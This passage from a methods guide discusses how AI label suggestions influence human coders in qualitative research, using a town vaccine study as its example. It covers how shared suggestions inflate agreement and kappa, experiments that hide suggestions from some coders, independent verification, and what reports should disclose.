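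Replacing a narrow label with a broader one loses information when the excerpt supports the narrow label. For example, a resident's comment that "They made it in ten months" supports *rushed development*, so changing the label to *safety worries* omits what the resident said about speed.

### What decides between help and harm

Accuracy alone does not determine whether a model helps. Its suggestions matter only when it disagrees with the coder, and their net effect is:

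change in correct labels = (cases where only the model is right × how often coders follow it) − (cases where only the coder is right × how often coders follow it)

Suggestions from a model that is less accurate than the coder can still improve coding if the coder follows them more often when they are right. Suppose that, out of 100 excerpts in the town study, only the model is right on 15 and only the coder is right on 20. If coders are as discerning as the people in Berger and colleagues' pooled data, they follow the model on 34% of the excerpts where only it is right and 20% of those where only they are right. They gain about five correct labels and lose four. If they followed the model equally often in both cases, they would lose more than they gained.

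Suggestions can also raise overall accuracy while making the coding of an important label worse. If the five gains are all *side effects* and three of the four losses are *religious objections*, which has only six true cases, accuracy rises by one point but the count of religious objections may fall by half. A health department that plans to work with local churches would be better off without those suggestions.

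The calculation also assumes that each excerpt has a correct label. When two labels are equally defensible, a suggestion can make coders agree without making any of them more accurate. The codebook may be the cause. Lyberg reports that in an evaluation of industry codes in a Swedish labour survey, only about 24% of the errors were entirely the coder's fault, and most came from the list of codes or the aids for applying it. If coders disagree because two definitions overlap, suggestions could keep the team from noticing the overlap.

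Expertise has mixed effects on whether suggestions help. Less skilled coders make more errors that suggestions can correct, as Fort and Sagot's weaker coder did. Levy's clinicians used their expertise to reject most wrong concepts, but they also stopped looking for terms the software had missed, which they were better able to find than less skilled coders.

The purpose of the labels determines which errors matter most. Random slips often cancel out in totals, but systematic errors do not. Slips do much more harm in studies of change. In an early Swedish study of people's movements between jobs, only 40% of the apparent changes in major occupation group were real, and the rest were coding errors. A model that coded the same job description the same way each time would remove many false changes, even if it was consistently wrong about some jobs. The same suggestions could therefore improve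 a study of job changes and distort a count of occupations.

Suggestions from stronger models are more likely to help on average. Hudde and Taflinger compared eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral with two master's students on 1,419 answers about dating, using 15 codes. They measured how well each matched the codes the researchers had agreed on. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.65 and 0.66 for the students. Smaller models such as GPT-5 nano did considerably worse than the students, so recently released models do not always give good suggestions. Most models improved when the prompt included 200 answers the researchers had coded.

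The differences in accuracy hardly affected the researchers' test of whether people's answers predicted their interest in dating profiles from the other party. The result was almost the same with the students' codes, the researchers' own codes or those of any mid-range model. The analysis used only four broad groups, such as *willing* and *unwilling*, so confusing two reasons for refusing had no effect on it, though it would matter to someone studying why people refuse.

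The models were most accurate on the 56% of answers where both students matched the researchers' code, and less accurate on the other 44%, which people had also found harder to code. Hudde and Taflinger did not show the models' codes to the students, so it is unknown how seeing them would have affected the students' choices. The students would probably have corrected some of the models' slips, but on ambiguous answers they might have trusted the better models too much, as the workers with Desmond and colleagues' stronger model may have done.

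## How can a team detect the influence and reduce it?

Teams usually judge their coding by how often coders agree. This check can mislead when the coders have seen the same AI suggestions, because coders who accept the same suggestion will agree even if they would have chosen different categories on their own.

### How suggestions inflate agreement

Take an excerpt that three labels fit equally well. Two unaided coders who each pick one of them at random agree a third of the time. Now a model suggests one of the three. Each coder independently follows the suggestion with probability 0.6 and otherwise picks at random, as before. Both follow it in 36% of cases (0.6 × 0.6), and then they always agree. In the other 64%, at least one of them picks at random, so they agree a third of the time:

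agreement = 0.36 + 0.64 × 1/3 ≈ 0.57

Agreement rises from 33% to 57%, although neither coder has learned anything about the excerpt.

Kappa doesn't reliably correct for agreement caused by shared suggestions. If the model suggests each of the three labels equally often, over many excerpts on which coders would otherwise agree only by chance, coders still use each label a third of the time. Expected chance agreement stays at 33%, but observed agreement rises to 57%, so kappa rises from 0 to 0.36. Kappa would stay at 0 only if the model suggested the same label every time, because coders would then use that label so often that expected chance agreement would also be 57%.

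It helps to pair a coder who saw the suggestions with one who didn't. In the example, the two coders agree only a third of the time, no matter how often the first one follows the model.

In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) found that six analysts coding school improvement plans from Missouri agreed with each other more when they saw a language model's suggestions (average kappa 0.71) than when they worked unaided (0.57). Their agreement with the model's own labels also rose, from 55% to 73%, so much of the extra agreement between analysts probably came from the model. Schroeder and colleagues argue that higher agreement counts in favour of assisted labels only if the team has reason to believe that the model is correct more often than the coders.

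### Hiding some of the suggestions

A team can measure the influence by hiding suggestions on a random part of the material. The model suggests a label for every excerpt and the software stores them all, but coders see no suggestion on, say, 300 excerpts out of 1,000. Because the selection is random, both groups of excerpts should have a similar mix of content, so a clear difference in their labels is evidence that the suggestions influenced the coders. The team can also use the stored suggestions to estimate how often coders adopt them.

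Coders may continue to follow the model's tendencies on excerpts without suggestions, which would make the influence look smaller than it is. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which 100 people classified items with recommendations from a biased AI and 99 worked without them. When the recommendations stopped, the first group made fewer errors than before, but still more than the second group. The safest comparison therefore includes some coders who never see a suggestion.

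Having coders work unaided first keeps the suggestions from affecting their unaided coding, but it lets practice affect the comparison. In the main coding stage, Akter's analysts all worked unaided first, then with suggestions, and finally with suggestions and a warning about them. They coded 74 words per minute unaided and were fastest in the final condition, at 90, but practice alone might explain the difference. Gutiérrez and colleagues varied the order in their video study and found that suggestions saved more time once people had got used to the tool. Coders' reliance on suggestions might change in the same way, so it makes sense to spread the hidden excerpts over the whole project.

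A team needs about 200 excerpts labeled with suggestions and 200 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a label's share from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 4% to 8%, it needs about 550 of each. These figures assume that every decision is independent, so a team with only a few coders needs more. The test is more sensitive if some coders label the excerpts with suggestions and others label the same excerpts without them, because a difficult excerpt then affects both sets of labels.

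A small test can easily miss a real change. Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts used any of 13 topics with and without suggestions, and concluded that the analysts' choice of topics was stable. But the analysts coded only 36 passages from 12 plans. Without suggestions, they applied *academic assessments* to about 20% of passages, and that share would have had to change by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be significant.

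The unaided labels are also useful on their own. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined how often researchers reach wrong conclusions when models label their data. Using only a random sample of human expert labels produced fewer false positives than any technique that used a model's labels, but a small sample can miss real effects.

### Telling the three movements apart

The table below applies the test to the three invented outcomes for the town study, in which suggestions changed ten of 100 decisions. It assumes that unaided coders match the model on 60 excerpts.

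| Measure | Suggestions hidden | Towards the model only | Towards common labels only | Towards broader labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excerpts where the coder matches the model | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Average unaided share of the chosen labels | 27.5% | 24.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| Excerpts with the broad label *safety worries* | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Labels in use | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effective number of labels | 3.6 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |

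The second row measures movement towards common labels. For each decision, the team looks up how often unaided coders use the chosen label, then averages those percentages. Choosing *side effects* counts as 40% and choosing *trouble getting an appointment* counts as 10%, so the average rises when coders switch to labels that were already common.

The last row measures variety:

effective number of labels = 1 / Σp²

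Here p is each label's share. Five equally common labels give a value of 5, and the value falls as a few labels come to dominate.

Each of the first three measures in the table rises in only one of the three outcomes. The two measures of variety are less informative. The number of labels in use never changes, and the effective number rises when coders move to broader labels, because *safety worries* was initially rare. A team that looked only at variety would mistake this shift for richer coding.

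Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, report that labels in a real project were also more diverse when a language model helped people sort word meanings into the categories of the FrameNet database. This is evidence against the idea that suggestions generally push coders towards a few common labels, but it doesn't show whether the extra labels were broad or narrow.

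The two parts must be the same size when the team compares how many different labels coders used in each, because coders will normally use more rare labels on 700 excerpts than on 300. The team can draw a random 300 excerpts from the larger part.

A rare label's share of excerpts can stay the same even when coders miss more of the excerpts where it belongs. Suppose a sample is split into two equal parts, and specialists who saw no suggestions find ten *religious objections* in each. Coders find eight of the ten in the part where suggestions are hidden and five in the part where they are visible, so recall falls from 80% to 50%. If they also wrongly apply the label to three excerpts in the second part and none in the first, they use it eight times in each part and its share is unchanged.

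If the codebook has several levels, the team can test whether assisted coders choose more general labels by counting how often they choose a parent label where unaided coders choose one of its children. If the codebook has only one level, someone who doesn't know which labels came from assisted coders can judge whether one label includes another.

Akter and colleagues similarly compared the analysts' final list of 13 topics with the model's list of eight. Four topics matched exactly, five were missing from the model's list, and four fell under broader topics. For example, the model's *student assessment and achievement* covered the analysts' *academic assessments* and *academic goals*. Matching the lists topic by topic distinguishes missing topics from those covered by a broader one, which comparing the lengths of the lists cannot do.

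For inductive coding, Chen and colleagues' method merges everyone's labels into one list and scores each coder against it. Coverage is how much of the list the coder found, with more weight given to labels that several people found. Overlap is how much the coder shares with the others, and novelty reflects the labels only that coder found. Divergence is how far the coder's mix of labels differs from the others'. If suggestions make coders more alike, overlap should rise and novelty should fall.

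These scores also depend on the number of labels. When Chen and colleagues told a model to write too many labels, its coverage, overlap and novelty all rose. The scores vary with the model that merges the labels too, because Gemini 2.5 Pro merged more labels than three other models and gave higher coverage. A team should therefore use the same model to merge the assisted and unaided labels. Because merging can remove detail, the team should judge how broad the labels are before merging them.

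### Checking without seeing the first label

According to Lyberg, Statistics Sweden had largely replaced dependent verification with independent verification by 1986. In independent verification, a second coder labels the same item without seeing the first coder's label. Having coders write on separate sheets worked best, but the office could also cover the first code or photocopy the form.

A rule then decides the final code. In the 1960 US census, three people coded each item in the check, and the majority decided the code. In the 1970 censuses in the United States and Sweden, a third person coded an item only if the first two disagreed. If two coders agree on 80% of answers, the second method takes 220 decisions per 100 answers instead of 300.

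Independent verification is still expensive. Coding everything a second time independently roughly doubles the cost of coding, whereas checking codes that the verifier could see added a little over a fifth in the 1965 Swedish census. Cost kept Statistics Sweden from using independent verification throughout the 1970 census. Lyberg adds that the method is slower and more disruptive, and that supervisors take longer to learn that a coder's work is getting worse.

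Some errors remain even when independent coders agree. In a series of occupation coding tests, an expert judged 0.7% to 1.8% of majority codes to be wrong. Only one expert made those judgements, and Lyberg doubts that anyone codes complex answers without error. Still, there is a large contrast with dependent verification, where about half the original errors survive.

Independent coders can make the same mistake if they misread the same instruction. In Lyberg's example from cause-of-death coding, one diagnosis normally gets code 111, but a further instruction changes it to 123 if the form also lists a second diagnosis. Two coders who stop reading too early will outvote a third who reads to the end. US health officials tested whether poor coders worsen good coders' results in this way and found no such effect overall, though Lyberg thinks it must happen occasionally.

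A team can reduce the work by checking only a sample. Svensson's *Coding of survey responses* describes the routine that Statistics Sweden introduced in 2011. For most computer-assisted coding, a second person independently codes at least 5% of records in each survey, and someone settles the disagreements. The results show which coders need training and which entries in the reference files need correcting. The agency can also use them to adjust the published totals.

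The office's new coding tool could make the second coding less independent. When a coder opens a record, the tool searches reference files for matching categories and lets the coder enter the codes with one click. If the second coder sees the same search results, both may choose the same wrong category. Similarly, hiding the first coder's label from the second is not enough to keep their choices independent if an AI model shows both the same suggestion.

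### Using the model only to flag disagreements

A model can replace the second independent coder. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a procedure in which a person and a model each decide alone. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, another person breaks the tie. This procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among people and required 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. It is at least as good as the human vote if the model matches the people's accuracy.

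The number of human decisions saved depends on how often the coder and the model agree. If they agree on 70% of excerpts, the team needs 130 human decisions per 100 excerpts, while two human coders and a tie-breaker would need at least 200. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with showing people the AI's advice and found that keeping the decisions independent gave higher accuracy.

With a codebook of 20 labels, unlike a yes-or-no decision, the third person may choose a label that neither the coder nor the model gave, so the team needs a rule for three-way splits.

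Another version sends the disagreements back to the original coder, which takes fewer resources but pushes the labels toward the model's. If the coder and the model agree on 80 of 100 excerpts, the coder reviews only the other 20. Each label the coder changes to match the model's raises their agreement, and no revision can lower it, because the 80 excerpts where they already agreed aren't reviewed. Any mistakes they share in those 80 also remain. Mixing some of the 80 into the review, without telling the coder which ones they are, would address both problems.

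The team should also keep the coder's label out of the model's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on 219 items fell from 76% to 68% when its prompt included a wrong earlier label. The prompt also differed in other ways, so the label may not account for the whole drop.

### Choosing a label before seeing the suggestion

Teams that want coders to see the suggestions can at least have them choose a label first. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this order with legal cases in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). In the first of two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and judged how likely each was to be guilty. A supposed AI system assessed the first two defendants correctly and the third incorrectly. People judged less accurately when they saw the incorrect assessment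 before making their own.

Part of this result follows from the design, since the AI could not influence a judgement people had already made. The experiment shows that wrong advice did harm. A coding team also needs to know what people do once the advice appears, and what they lose when the advice is right.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was correct on 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, participants decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They followed it less often than when they saw it from the start. They relied less on its wrong answers but also rejected more of its correct ones, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

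When the AI is this accurate, extra caution can easily make people's answers less accurate. If people are right about 80% of pairs on their own, whether or not the AI is right, they will disagree with it on about 245 pairs in 1,000. The AI will be right about 185 of those and the person about 60. If people become equally more likely to keep their own answer in all these cases, they will lose more correct answers than they save. With a less accurate AI, the person would be right in more of the disagreements, so the same caution might help.

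Letting people decide whether to see the AI's advice had mixed effects. Participants followed the AI's answer more often when they had asked for it, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure. When they could ask for a rating of how similar the faces were, they relied on the AI less than participants who always saw it. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

Matching faces and judging defendants are different from applying a codebook, and neither study measured whether people moved towards common or broad labels. Coding before seeing the suggestions also loses much of the time they might save. A team could do this only for a sample, or for labels where a mistake would change the conclusions.

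### Confidence, alternatives and warnings

Evidence is mixed on whether showing the model's confidence helps. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people used AI advice first without confidence levels and then with them. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice when they saw the confidence levels, but they still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since the confidence levels came second. Kokje and colleagues cite three earlier face-matching studies in which similarity ratings did not reduce reliance on wrong advice. In their own study, such ratings were no more helpful overall than a plain answer.

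Schroeder and colleagues suggest that showing confidence or alternative labels might keep coders from labeling too much alike, but they did not test either. Desmond and colleagues gave workers labeling customer inquiries a shortlist of five labels with their probabilities, which made the workers more accurate. They did not compare the shortlist with a single suggestion or with a list without probabilities, so it is unknown how much each feature contributed. In principle, showing alternatives should at least help coders notice a rare label that the model usually ranks second, such as *religious objections*.

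Warning coders about anchoring seems to do little. In the final condition of Akter's main coding stage, analysts were warned about possible anchoring and told to be sceptical of the suggestions. They matched the model's labels 71% of the time, compared with 73% when they saw suggestions without the warning and 55% when they worked unaided.

The warning also had no clear benefit when analysts wrote their own lists of topics, working in pairs:

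| | Topics on the pair's list | Topics shared with the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided pair | 15 | 4 |
| Pair with the model's list | 8 | 3 |
| Pair with the model's list and a warning | 11 | 7 |

The warned pair wrote more topics than the other assisted pair, but more of their topics also matched the model's. Akter and colleagues describe both assisted lists as broader and more generic than the unaided one. That fits the idea that a draft leads people to broader labels, but each list came from only two people, who had merged their topics in discussion.

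### Specific labels first, "none of these" and rare labels

Three other remedies are supported mainly by reasoning about how suggestions work. Schroeder, Choi, Desmond and their colleagues did not test them in their coding experiments, so a team that adopts one should check its effect by randomly varying its use, just as it would randomly hide suggestions.

Listing specific labels before general ones might help coders who stop at the first label that fits. A coder who sees *side effects*, *rushed development* and *unknown ingredients* before *safety worries* has to pass over the narrower reasons to reach the broad one. But coders may guess at a specific reason when a resident has given only a vague one, so the team should check whether the narrower labels are accurate, as well as whether coders use them.

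A "none of these" button makes it easier to reject a poor suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* found that people made fewer corrections when each one took more work. The button should make clear whether the coder is rejecting the suggestions or every label in the codebook. A "none of these suggestions" button can open the full codebook, while a separate "no label fits" button can record an excerpt that may need a new label. If one button covers both, coders may use it to avoid searching the codebook, and the team won't know which excerpts the codebook fails to cover.

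Correcting for class imbalance makes the model suggest rare labels more often. Developers can give examples of rare labels more weight in training or adjust the model's probabilities afterwards. One simple adjustment divides each label's probability by that label's share of the material, but this can overcorrect badly.

In the earlier example of 100 look-alike excerpts, the model gives *side effects* a probability of 0.60 and *religious objections* 0.40. If the two labels cover 40% and 2% of all excerpts, dividing each probability by its label's share gives adjusted scores of 1.5 and 20. The model now suggests *religious objections* for all 100 excerpts, although only 40 are about religion. If coders follow half the suggestions they would otherwise disagree with, the number coded as *religious objections* rises from 40 to 70. Without the adjustment, it would have fallen to 20.

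A milder correction might work better, but the team would have to tune it on labels from unaided coders. Showing both labels leaves the probabilities unchanged and does not require the team to decide how strongly to favour the rare one.

### What a research report should disclose

*Large Language Model Hacking* recommends that researchers report every model, version, prompt and setting they tried, and explain how they chose among them. It also recommends deciding on the selection rules before the analysis and publishing both the model's labels and the human ones. The advice is for research that uses models' labels as data, but it applies equally to suggestions, since a different prompt could have led coders to choose different labels.

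When people made the final choice, readers also need to know what those people saw:

- whether a model drafted any of the codebook, and which labels the team added, merged or removed
- how many labels the screen showed, in what order, and whether it filled any in
- whether coders chose a label before seeing the suggestion
- which excerpts and coders had no suggestions, and how the team selected them
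- how often coders matched the suggestions when they could see them and when they could not
- agreement scores and label shares, separately for assisted and unaided coding
- whether the people who made the reference labels had seen the model's output

The main facts of the town study would fit in a few sentences: "A model suggested one label per excerpt. Coders saw the suggestion on 700 randomly chosen excerpts and labeled the other 300 without it. Their labels matched the model's on 78% of the excerpts with suggestions and 61% of those without. *Religious objections* made up 3% of labels with suggestions and 6% without."

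A reader could work out from this that uptake was about 17 percentage points and that the count of religious objections may be too low. If the team also publishes the model's suggestion and each coder's label for every excerpt, other researchers can check whether any missing objections were given the model's label, a more common one or a broader one.
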